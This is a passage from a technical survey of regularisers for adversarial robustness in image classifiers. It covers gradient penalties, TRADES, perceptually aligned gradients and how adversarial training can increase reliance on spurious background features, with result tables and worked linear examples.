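Jakubovitz and Giryes add the penalty in a second training phase, after ordinary training, which requires one more backpropagation step per update. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the penalty cut the average Jacobian norm from 0.14 to 0.03. The penalised networks resisted FGSM and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, better than networks trained on adversarial examples did. They were competitive against an attack that changes only a few pixels. None of these attacks is a substitute for AutoAttack,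 so this comparison too is mostly of historical interest.

More recent work has tried to reduce the computation that such penalties need. Exact Jacobians take too much computation for large networks, so *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) estimates a Jacobian norm from a few matrix-vector products, each requiring about as much computation as a backward pass. Updating the penalty only once every several steps made the extra time negligible. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses a regulariser that needs no input gradients. With standard settings, it improved robustness but reduced test accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

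A network with a low average gradient can also still be very sensitive to small changes in a few pictures, which benefits an attacker. According to *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026), the most extreme gradients under an input-gradient penalty can be nearly four times as large as under a penalty applied at every layer.

### Gradient penalties compared with adversarial training

For years, gradient penalties did poorly on large datasets. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer to the robustness of adversarial training by penalising the l1 norm of the loss gradient on clean images only. They used a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, and tested it on ImageNet with AutoAttack. They compared it with a network adversarially trained on three-step PGD attacks at 4/255.

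| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the time. The gap between the two methods grew from 0.4 points at the smallest budget to 4.5 at the largest, as expected from a method that relies on a linear approximation. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

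Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. At 8/255, a small network had 39.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. Clean accuracy was higher with the penalty (77.74% compared with 69.81%). Both robust accuracies are far below that of RobustBench's leading network, which is much larger and was also trained on synthetic images.

The following tests indicate that the penalised Swin Transformer's robustness is real and not an artefact of gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), which includes Jacobian-regularised networks in its tests, suggests checking for masking by replacing a weak attack with a stronger one, which should not cause a large drop in a robust model's accuracy. The Swin Transformer had about 54% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 51.58% under AutoAttack. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based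 attacks changed the result by only 0.02 points. Attacks transferred from the adversarially trained network reduced accuracy less than direct ones, and accuracy fell towards zero as the allowed perturbation grew.

The result depends heavily on the network's activation function, which each unit applies to its input. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained versions of a ResNet-50 that differed only in this function. With ReLU, the network trained with the penalty reached 16.94% clean accuracy and 6.82% robust accuracy. With GELU, a smooth alternative, it reached 60.34% and 30.00%, close to the 59.34% and 32.64% of adversarial training. Changing the activation function changed the robust accuracy of adversarial training by only about a percentage point.

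Their explanation is that the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every kink, so training is not guaranteed to work when it has to follow the slope of a penalty that contains this gradient. They also needed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a low initial learning rate. Earlier attempts may have failed partly for these reasons, rather than because small gradients are of little use.

The remaining gap seems to arise a short distance from the clean pictures. On the clean pictures, the gradients of both networks had an average l2 length of 0.31, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. Along the path to an attacked picture, however, the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the penalised network. Adding random noise to the pictures before computing the penalty raised robust accuracy only slightly, from 51.66% to 52.04%. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues instead fine-tuned the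 adversarially trained network with the penalty on attacked pictures, it reached 56.49%, slightly more than adversarial training alone, but this method again requires computing attacks during training.

Unlike one-step adversarial training, training with the gradient penalty did not collapse over long runs. At one point the FGSM-trained Swin Transformer had 52% accuracy against FGSM but less than 10% against 100-step PGD. If computing time is limited, a gradient penalty on a smooth network therefore looks safer than plain FGSM training, though multi-step adversarial training is still more robust.

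### Matching outputs and features

Another family of regularisers keeps the attack but changes what the network learns from it. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains on the correct labels of clean pictures and adds a penalty for any difference between the predictions on the clean and the attacked picture:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x), p(x + δ) ) ]

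p(x) is the predicted probabilities, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β gives more weight to stable predictions relative to accuracy on clean pictures. Each training step still needs an inner attack, so the method saves little time compared with adversarial training.

For small budgets, output matching and gradient penalties are closely related. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) studies an objective very similar to TRADES for tasks with labels 0 and 1. Its penalty measures how far an attacker can push the output towards the wrong label. If the loss is the absolute difference between output and label, the worst-case loss is exactly the clean loss plus this push, so the objective is the same as adversarial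 training. As the budget shrinks, the push divided by the budget tends to the dual norm of the output's gradient. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, this objective with an added penalty on large weights gave very similar results to ordinary adversarial training, with slightly higher robust accuracy.

A network can also match clean and attacked pictures before it computes the scores. Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, train on the attacked picture x′ and penalise the distance between the last-layer features G of the two pictures:

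L(θ, x′, y) + λ · (l2 length of G(x) − G(x′))

Adversarial training only requires both pictures to be on the correct side of the decision boundary, while this penalty also pulls them close together. Liu and JaJa combine it with attention, a component that gives each location in the picture a weight between 0 and 1. A small network compares the features at each location with a summary of the whole picture, and locations that fit it better receive more weight. The last layer then uses the weighted sum of the local features.

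They tested each part separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 200 steps of PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, direct attack | Robust accuracy, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.79% | 38.64% | 56.49% |
| With feature matching | 79.52% | 43.70% | 56.25% |
| With attention | 82.43% | 40.72% | 58.04% |
| With both | 81.20% | 44.54% | 57.53% |

Matching produces most of the gain against direct attacks, while attention produces the gain in clean accuracy. In a network three times as wide, combining the two raised robust accuracy from 37.20% to 40.67%. But matching alone did not help against attacks transferred from a separately trained copy, so the improvement may partly reflect adversarial examples becoming harder for PGD to find rather than fewer in number.

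Testing with AutoAttack could settle this, and it can give considerably lower accuracy than PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* includes a network with 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. A gain of five or six points measured only with PGD is therefore too small to rely on.

### Which features a gradient penalty favours

Lunk and colleagues note that the gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so an l1 gradient penalty is the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty for using a feature therefore depends on the weight it needs. Suppose three patterns predict "water bird" equally reliably but differ in contrast. The outline of the body changes its input value by 1, faint barring in the plumage changes its input by 0.1, and the water behind the bird changes its input by 2. To move the score by 1, the classifier needs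 a weight of 1 on the outline, 10 on the barring or 0.5 on the water.

The penalty therefore most strongly discourages the network from using the barring, as adversarial training would. But relying on the water incurs an even smaller penalty than relying on the outline of the bird. A gradient penalty does not depend on whether a pattern belongs to the object unless someone restricts the penalty to marked regions, as Ross (2018) does in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*.

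### Lowering confidence along adversarial directions

Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, use the input gradient in a different way, with the explicit aim of removing spurious features. Their method, RCAD, takes a large step along the gradient and trains the network to be unsure about the result:

x̃ = x + α · g

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) − λ · H(x̃) ]

H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when the network considers all labels equally likely. The step is about ten times as large as in adversarial training, so x̃ no longer looks like the original picture. RCAD rewards the network for being uncertain about x̃, whereas adversarial training would train it to predict the original label. Training with RCAD takes at most 30% longer than usual.

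The argument for RCAD starts from a linear classifier with one informative input and many inputs that are pure noise. In a small training set, some of the noise matches the labels by chance, and ordinary training gives it weight. A large step against the label brings most examples close to the decision boundary along the informative input, so any remaining confidence comes mainly from the noise. Raising the entropy of the predictions on these moved examples therefore shrinks the weights on the noise. Setlur and colleagues proved that these weights approach zero if there are enough examples, the classes are far enough apart and the step is large enough.

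If the step is too small, the changed example still contains the informative feature, and training the classifier to be unsure about that example teaches it to ignore the feature. In a test with 20 training examples, a step of 0.7 removed almost all dependence on the noise and brought test accuracy to 100%, while ordinary training did not get beyond 70%. A step of 0.01 made the classifier depend on the noise more than before. In a small neural network with 625 inputs, only two of them informative, the method raised test accuracy from 80.4% to 94.9%, while FGSM training gave 78.8%.

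The gains on photographs were smaller. Clean accuracy rose from 95.2% to 95.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 28.5% to 30.4% on CIFAR-100 with only 2,000 training pictures. RCAD had 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a one-step FGSM attack, but this is weak evidence of robustness. An ordinary network still had 88.3% accuracy under the same attack, while stronger attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to zero.

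Setlur and colleagues assume that adversarial directions consist of spurious features. However, Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled pictures suggests that adversarial perturbations also contain patterns that help to classify new photographs. If RCAD had removed many of those patterns, clean accuracy should have fallen. Instead it rose, most of all when training pictures were scarce, which fits better with RCAD removing patterns that appeared in the training pictures by chance.

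With more training data, noise stops matching the labels, but a background that is really correlated with the label, such as the lake behind a gull, remains predictive. If 95% of water birds in a collection appear over water, adding more pictures from that collection does not stop water from predicting the label. The proof does not cover such backgrounds, because it assumes that the spurious inputs have no real correlation with the label.

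## Regularisers that make input gradients resemble the object

The saliency map of an ordinary image classifier usually looks like noise, even when the classifier is accurate. In an adversarially trained network, the large entries of the input gradient tend to follow the outline and parts of the object. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Using the gradient to change a frog picture so that an ordinary network's "horse" score rises gives a grainy frog, while the same procedure on a robust network produces something that looks like a horse. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the picture, also produces aligned gradients.

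Robust networks tend to have input gradients that resemble the object. If the reverse is also true, training a network to have such gradients should make it robust without any attacks during training. Several regularisers are based on this idea.

### Why robust networks have clearer saliency maps

The maps of adversarially trained networks are sparse, with most entries close to zero. In October 2026 Lunk and colleagues attributed this to the l1 gradient penalty implied by l-infinity attacks. Suppose an object changes one input value by 1 and another by 0.5, and a linear classifier has to raise its score by 1 in response. The weights with the smallest l1 norm are 1 and 0, so the classifier ignores the second value, whereas the weights with the smallest l2 norm are 0.8 and 0.4, so it uses both.

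The theorem covers binary classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with the objective similar to TRADES. As the training set and the network grow without limit, and the attack budget and the penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest achievable loss. If several classifiers share that loss, training selects one that minimises the average l1 norm of the input gradient plus a measure of complexity.

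Experiments on deeper networks are consistent with the theorem. ResNets adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had sparser gradients than normally trained ResNets, even at budgets so small that clean accuracy barely changed. Adversarial training with l2 attacks, however, did not make the gradients sparser.

Sparsity does not determine where the remaining large entries in the gradient fall. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, address this with the idea of a manifold. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and natural pictures lie on a thin surface among them, called the manifold. A small change along this surface turns a photograph into another plausible one, so a gradient that points along it looks like a meaningful change to the picture. Gradients that point off the surface look like noise.

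They proved that, for very small random noise, the share of a network's sensitivity that lies off the manifold equals the share of the squared gradient length that points off it:

E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

Here u is the noise and u_off is its off-manifold part. If the gradient has length 3 along the surface and length 4 off it, the ratio is 16/(9 + 16), or 0.64. Shrinking the gradient's off-manifold part to length 1 lowers the ratio to 0.1.

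A gradient penalty applies equally to both parts of the gradient, but the classification loss counteracts it only along the manifold, where the network needs some sensitivity to tell frogs from horses. Classifying the training pictures requires no sensitivity off the manifold, so the off-manifold part should shrink first. Srinivas and colleagues argue this without proving it, but their measurements support it. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robustness objective at many strengths, and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them. As the objective became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

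Srinivas and colleagues measured alignment by comparing each network's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the picture to make it more typical of its class. The similarity peaked at an intermediate regularisation strength and then declined, so more of it does not always give more object-like gradients.

### Training the gradient to pass for a photograph

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, were among the first to test the reverse link. Their method, JARN, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce pictures that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. In JARN the classifier's own input gradient takes the place of the generated picture. Each training step works as follows:

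1. Add random noise of up to ε to every input value and compute the classification loss.
2. Compute the gradient J of that loss with respect to the picture. (Chan and colleagues call it the Jacobian.) It has the same shape as the picture.
3. Pass J through an adaptor, a single layer that mixes the colour channels at each pixel and brings the values into the range of a picture. The result is J′.
4. Give both the picture x and J′ to the discriminator, which estimates the probability D that its input is a real picture.
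5. Update the networks using the loss below.

L_adv = log D(x) + log(1 − D(J′))

The discriminator's updates raise L_adv, which makes the discriminator better at telling pictures from gradients. The adaptor's updates lower L_adv. The classifier's updates lower the ordinary loss plus λ · L_adv, so its gradients look more like pictures. Using the method only in the last quarter of training gave similar robustness and saved time.

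On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the results depended heavily on how long the attack ran:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 5-step PGD | 10-step PGD | 20-step PGD | Seconds per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 94.0% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.5% | not reported |
| JARN | 93.9% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% | 217 |
| Seven-step adversarial | 87.3% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% | 704 |
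| JARN with one-step adversarial | 84.8% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 294 |

JARN's accuracy was still falling quickly at 20 steps, so a longer attack would probably reduce it further. Random noise alone gives about half of the 15.5%. Combining JARN with one-step adversarial training is more impressive, because one-step training alone left 0.01% accuracy under the same attack. But Chan and colleagues tested only with FGSM and PGD, so the combination's 0.8-point advantage over seven-step training is too small to rely on.

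The theory behind JARN is also weaker than it may appear. Chan and colleagues cite a bound on the distance from a picture to the decision boundary, calculated as if the network were linear nearby:

distance ≤ |x · g| / ‖g‖ + C / ‖g‖

In this bound, g is the gradient of the gap between the two highest scores, and C is a positive constant. The first term measures how well the gradient aligns with the picture. Better alignment raises the upper limit on the distance, but the distance itself can stay small.

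JARN's discriminator also compares gradients with whole photographs rather than with the objects in them. For a gull on a lake, a gradient that reproduces the lake as well as the gull would look more like a photograph. JARN's saliency maps covered more of the picture than the adversarially trained network's maps, in which large values clustered around the object.

### Separating the direction of the gradient from its size

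The direction of a gradient can affect robustness even if no penalty limits its length. Suppose a linear classifier's "horse" score has to rise by 10 between a frog picture and a horse picture that are an l2 distance of 10 apart. If the gradient points straight from the frog picture to the horse picture, it only needs a length of 1, and an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 can raise the score by at most 0.5. If the cosine of the angle between the gradient and that direction is 0.1, the gradient needs a length of 10, and the same attacker can raise the score by 5.

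Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks to have gradients that point towards each class:

minimise over θ: L(θ, x, y) + λ · sum over all labels k of [ 1 − cos( ∇z_k(x), t_k(x) ) ]

∇z_k is the gradient of the score for label k, and t_k is a target direction. A simple target is the average picture of class k minus the current picture. A more elaborate one, computed with a diffusion model, is the change that makes the picture more typical of class k minus the change that makes it more typical of pictures in general. Training uses no attacked pictures.

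They tested ResNet-18 networks with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and on STL, which has larger images but only 5,000 for training. The l-infinity budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for STL, and the l2 budget was 0.5 for both.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 l2 | CIFAR-10 l-infinity | STL clean | STL l2 | STL l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 82.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
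| Aligned with class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% | 70.66% | 58.90% | 33.71% |
| Aligned with diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% | 74.79% | 65.96% | 43.53% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% | 54.99% | 46.04% | 23.33% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% | 54.90% | 46.33% | 28.30% |

These results are the best evidence that the link between object-like gradients and robustness runs in both directions. Even the crude class averages produced substantial l2 robustness, and on STL they beat adversarial training, so the benefit does not depend entirely on knowledge from a diffusion model. Increasing λ made the gradients more object-like and the networks more robust. Adding the alignment term to TRADES raised a larger network's robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78% under l-infinity attacks and from 57.41% to 62.66% under l2 attacks, which were not part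 of its training.

However, alignment lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12 to 15 points, and it protected against l-infinity attacks much less well than adversarial training on those attacks. The cosine in the loss ignores the gradient's length, but training may have shortened the gradients anyway, so these results do not fully isolate the effect of direction.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues, in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, come closer to separating the two. Their regulariser pulls the gradient of the correct label's score towards a target saliency map and also penalises the gradient's length. Some target maps came from an ordinary network and others from an adversarially trained one. Some were plain gradients, and others used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture (50 here) to remove speckle. As a control,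 they randomly scrambled the pixels of the adversarially trained network's SmoothGrad maps.

On CIFAR-10, under 40 steps of PGD at 8/255, networks trained to match the scrambled maps had 1.87% accuracy, and those trained to match an ordinary network's SmoothGrad maps had 1.84%. Penalising only the Jacobian's norm gave 2.51%. Using maps from an adversarially trained network raised accuracy to 8.2% with plain gradients and 14.25% with SmoothGrad. All these regularised networks had about 85% accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained network itself had 25.37% accuracy under the attack and 90.34% on clean images.

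In another experiment on handwritten digits, Noack and colleagues scrambled between 10% and 100% of each map's pixels. More scrambling made the networks less robust even though it also shortened their gradients, so small gradients cannot fully explain the robustness. A network trained to match a robust network's map may simply copy its choice of features. Noack and colleagues think more than copying is involved, because the smoothed maps worked better than the plain ones. They do not recommend the method as a defence, since it first requires an adversarially trained network.

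### Aligning gradients with the input itself

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, use a target that needs no second network. Their regulariser, gradient-feature alignment, compares the features F_i at layer i with the gradient of the loss with respect to those same features:

minimise over θ: L(θ, x, y) + sum over layers i of β_i · [ 1 − cos( F_i, ∇L with respect to F_i ) ]

The β_i set the strength at each layer, and the main version of DeepDefense applies the term to the first three layers. The supporting proposition concerns the input. If the gradient is exactly parallel to x, it equals c · x for some number c. For any perturbation δ orthogonal to x, meaning that x · δ = 0, the first-order change in the loss is then

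g · δ = c · (x · δ) = 0

For example, if x = (3, 4) and δ = (0.04, −0.03), the two terms of the dot product x·δ are 0.12 and −0.12, which cancel, so δ is perpendicular to x. Lin and colleagues argue that perturbations parallel to x matter less because they only strengthen or weaken features already in the picture.

But an attacker does not have to choose an orthogonal perturbation. An FGSM step is never orthogonal to an aligned gradient, and the damage from the best l2 attack depends to first order on the gradient's length, not its direction. The proposition also leaves out curvature, and its condition does not hold on new pictures. At the first layer, the average cosine was about 0.93 on training pictures but 0.54 on test pictures. At a cosine of 0.54, about 71% of the squared gradient length is orthogonal to the features.

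The CIFAR-10 results point to gradient masking. DeepDefense had 74.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 24.6% for adversarial training. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered DeepDefense's accuracy to 57.3%. Athalye and colleagues list a gradient-free attack outperforming PGD as a warning sign of gradient masking. Under AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD, DeepDefense had 19.4% accuracy, below the 28.0% for adversarial training.

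Lin and colleagues also report 86.5% accuracy for DeepDefense under AutoAttack, but that figure cannot be right. Their undefended network scored 86.3% on the same test but 0.1% under one of AutoAttack's component attacks. At the same budget, a working AutoAttack would reduce DeepDefense's accuracy to at most about 19%.

### Smoothing the input density

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, take a different route to cleaner maps. They call a feature non-robust if its contribution to the scores fluctuates from picture to picture, which is broader than the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. Their method treats the classifier's scores z_k as an implicit estimate of how common each picture is. This marginal density is proportional to the sum of e^(z_k) over all labels. The regulariser penalises the gradient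 of its logarithm:

R = ‖ sum over k of p_k(x) · ∇z_k(x) ‖

R is the length of the average of the labels' score gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities p_k. Yang and colleagues argue that penalising the gradient of only one label's score lets the network use features that fluctuate for other labels. But when a network is nearly certain of one label, the weighted average is almost the same as that label's gradient. If two labels each have a probability of 0.5 and exactly opposite gradients, R is zero even though a tiny change to the input can change the predicted label.

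The first test of the method used BlockMNIST, which places a meaningless block above or below each handwritten digit. A saliency map should not highlight the block. The maps assigned it an importance (lower is better) of 3.66 after ordinary training, 3.46 with a gradient penalty, 2.31 with PGD adversarial training and 2.26 with density smoothing. Clean accuracy fell from 99.1% to 93.1%. The block does not predict the digit, so this test measures sensitivity to irrelevant patterns, not reliance on spurious ones.

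Two other datasets, CelebA-Hair and Waterbirds, do contain spurious features. CelebA-Hair contains celebrity faces labelled by hair colour. Most of the blond people in it are women, and an ordinary network often misclassifies blond men. Yang and colleagues included Group DRO for comparison, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that gives extra weight in training to the group with the highest loss.

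| Training | CelebA-Hair, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.9% | 62.9% |
| Group DRO | 59.4% | 63.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 82.7% | 58.2% |
| Density smoothing | 85.6% | 63.8% |
| Density smoothing with Group DRO | 83.0% | 73.8% |

The gain on CelebA-Hair is large, but a plain gradient penalty achieves nearly all of it, and the remaining 3 points are within the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, density smoothing alone made no clear difference, and the gradient penalty lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 5 points.

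Gradient penalties favour high-contrast patterns, which may explain why the results differ between CelebA-Hair and Waterbirds. In CelebA-Hair, the core feature has high contrast because blond and dark hair differ greatly in brightness. In Waterbirds, the strongest contrast may be in the background.

### Reading an object-like saliency map

Adversarial training can produce sparser saliency maps that still shift noticeably when the network's scores hardly change. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini index, a measure of how concentrated a map is, from 0.49 to 0.68. Noise in the image also changed the maps less. But output-side stability, which compares changes in the map with changes in the network's scores, got worse on all three datasets.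 On CIFAR-10, the measure rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better.

Part of this may come from the measure itself, which divides the change in a network's map by the change in its scores. If noise changes an ordinary network's map by 10 units and its scores by 5, the ratio is 2. If the same noise changes a robust network's map by 6 and its scores by 2, the ratio is 3, even though the robust network's map and scores are both more stable.

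Blurring the internal features during adversarial training partly reversed the effect, most clearly on pictures of clothing and hardly at all on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues then showed maps from these two datasets to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. Asked to pick the most comprehensible map, 58% chose the one from the blurred network, 27% the one from plain adversarial training and 15% the one from ordinary training. Yet the blurred networks had slightly lower robust accuracy than the plain adversarially trained ones, so people's preference for a map is a poor guide to small differences in robustness. The mismatch can also be larger, as in one defence that combines several image resolutions and has object-like gradients but little robustness.

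Object-like maps are even weaker evidence about spurious features. Srinivas and colleagues divided each picture into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. They proved that the best possible classifier has no gradient on the distractor. When they added a letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distractor, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, than an ordinary network was. But water behind most water birds carries information about the label, so it belongs to the signal under this definition. The best classifier for such data would have gradients on the water as well as on the bird.

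A network may rely on the water even when its gradient map shows only the bird, because the gradient measures the effect of changing each pixel slightly. For example, if a lake covers 2,000 input values with a gradient of 0.001 each, and the bill covers 20 values with a gradient of 0.05 each, the bill is 50 times as bright as the lake on the map. But if the score is linear, changing every lake value by 0.5 shifts the score by 1, while the same change to the bill shifts it by 0.5. Only a test that replaces or disrupts the whole background would reveal the network's reliance on the lake.

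## When robustness to attack increases reliance on spurious features

The lake barely shows on a saliency map, and an attacker can't change the score much by perturbing it. With the gradients in that example and an l2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can shift the score by only about 0.02 through the lake, but by 0.11 through the bill. Training a network to withstand small perturbations may therefore make it rely more on the lake. Moayeri and colleagues proved that this can happen in a linear model and found signs of it in most of the adversarially trained image classifiers they tested.

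### The linear model

The model predicts a number y from several core and spurious input values, which follow a joint normal distribution. The true y is a weighted sum of the core values plus random noise. The spurious values correlate with the core values but add no information about y once the core values are known, so with enough data, ordinary training gives them a weight of zero.

Adversarial training minimises the squared error after the worst perturbation within the budget:

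E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ( y − θ · (x + δ) )² ]

For a linear model, the attacker can move the output by at most ε · ‖θ‖\*, where θ is the list of weights and ‖θ‖\* its dual norm. The best attack pushes the output further in whichever direction it is already wrong, so the squared error becomes (|y − θ · x| + ε · ‖θ‖\*)². Averaging this over the normal distribution gives an exact formula:

loss = σ² + 2k · ε · σ · ‖θ‖\* + ε² · ‖θ‖\*², with k = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

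Here σ² is the ordinary mean squared error. The other two terms grow with the dual norm of the weights, so adversarial training favours weights with a smaller dual norm, even if they make the ordinary error somewhat larger. A smaller norm limits how much an attacker can change the prediction, and using spurious features can help to reduce the norm.

How much spurious features help against an attack depends on the norm used to limit the attack. Suppose a core and a spurious feature nearly always move together, so a model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each.

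- An l1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, and the dual norm is the largest single weight. Splitting the weight halves the damage, from ε to 0.5ε.
- For an l2 budget, the dual norm is the length of the weight vector, and splitting reduces the damage to 0.71ε.
- For an l-infinity budget, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The damage is ε either way.

An l1 or l2 attacker has one perturbation budget to divide among all the features. If the model uses only core features, the attacker can use the whole budget on those and leave the spurious features intact. The spurious features are therefore worth using, even though they predict y less well. An l-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full ε at once, so adding a feature does not weaken the attack on each one.

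Moayeri and colleagues solved the model numerically for two core and three spurious features, and measured the share of the squared weights on the spurious ones. Under l1 and l2 attacks, this share rose with the attack budget. For large l1 budgets, it levelled off at three fifths, the proportion of features that were spurious, because penalising the largest weight eventually makes all the weights equal. Under l-infinity attacks, the spurious features received no weight as long as they had the same scale as the core ones.

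A feature's scale matters because larger values need smaller weights, which is also why gradient penalties favour high-contrast patterns. If the spurious feature's values are three times as large, its weight can be a third as large, so an l-infinity attacker who changes the feature by ε moves the output by only ε/3. When Moayeri and colleagues scaled up the spurious features, models trained against l-infinity attacks began to rely on them too, and relied on them more at larger attack budgets.

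They then broke the correlations by adding random noise to the numbers that generate the spurious features. This shift consistently degraded the performance of an adversarially trained model that used all the features more than that of one restricted to core features. Before the shift, the unrestricted model's clean error was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than the restricted model's.

The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate input values, which suits a background better than a colour cast over the whole picture. It also describes the best solution under unlimited data, not what a network learns from a finite training set. Ordinary training ignores spurious features in this model, so adversarial training could never reduce reliance on them, but real networks already use backgrounds without adversarial training.

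### A worked example with two features

A gradient penalty can have the same effect, since it approximates adversarial training for small perturbations. In a linear model, penalising the squared length of the output's gradient is ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights.

Let y equal the core feature x₁, which has variance 1. The spurious feature x₂ equals x₁ plus independent noise with variance 0.25. With a penalty strength of 0.5, training minimises

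E[ (y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)² ] + 0.5 · (w₁² + w₂²)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

1.5 · w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ + 1.75 · w₂ = 1

The solution is w₁ ≈ 0.46 and w₂ ≈ 0.31. While the correlation holds, the error is (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.25 · w₂², or about 0.08. If x₂ becomes independent of x₁ but keeps its variance of 1.25, the error is (1 − w₁)² + 1.25 · w₂², or about 0.41.

| Model | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Length of weights | Error, correlation intact | Error, correlation broken |
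|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty, both features | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Penalty, core feature only | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Without the penalty, the model gives no weight to x₂, which is only a noisy copy of x₁. Once the penalty is added, using x₂ lowers the error and shortens the weight vector. On any test set that preserves the correlation, the model with both features therefore looks more accurate and more resistant to l2 attacks.

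The corresponding penalty for l-infinity attacks is 0.5 · (|w₁| + |w₂|). It gives weights of 0.75 and 0, so the model still ignores x₂. But if we change the units of x₂ so that its values triple, the weights become 0.08 and 0.22, and nearly all of the prediction comes from the spurious feature. The error is 0.17 while the correlation holds and 1.40 once it breaks, which is worse than always predicting zero.

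### Tests on image classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like this using twenty adversarially trained ResNets from a public collection, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet. For each architecture there were five l2 budgets, from 0.25 to 5, and five l-infinity budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The comparison networks had the same architectures and ordinary training.

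ImageNet-9, a test by Xiao and colleagues, pastes objects onto new backgrounds. The background gap is the accuracy a network loses when the backgrounds are random instead of from the object's own class. Nine of the ten l2-trained networks and five of the ten l-infinity-trained networks had a larger gap than the ordinary network. These gaps may understate the effect, because robust networks are less accurate to begin with and so have less accuracy to lose. The ResNet-50 with the largest l2 budget lost 18.9% of its same-class accuracy when the backgrounds were random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

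For Waterbirds, the researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer to separate water birds from land birds. They then compared accuracy on birds shown against their usual background and against the other one. The gap was larger than the ordinary network's for all ten networks trained against l2 attacks and for six of the ten trained against l-infinity attacks. On both datasets, the gap grew almost steadily with the training budget.

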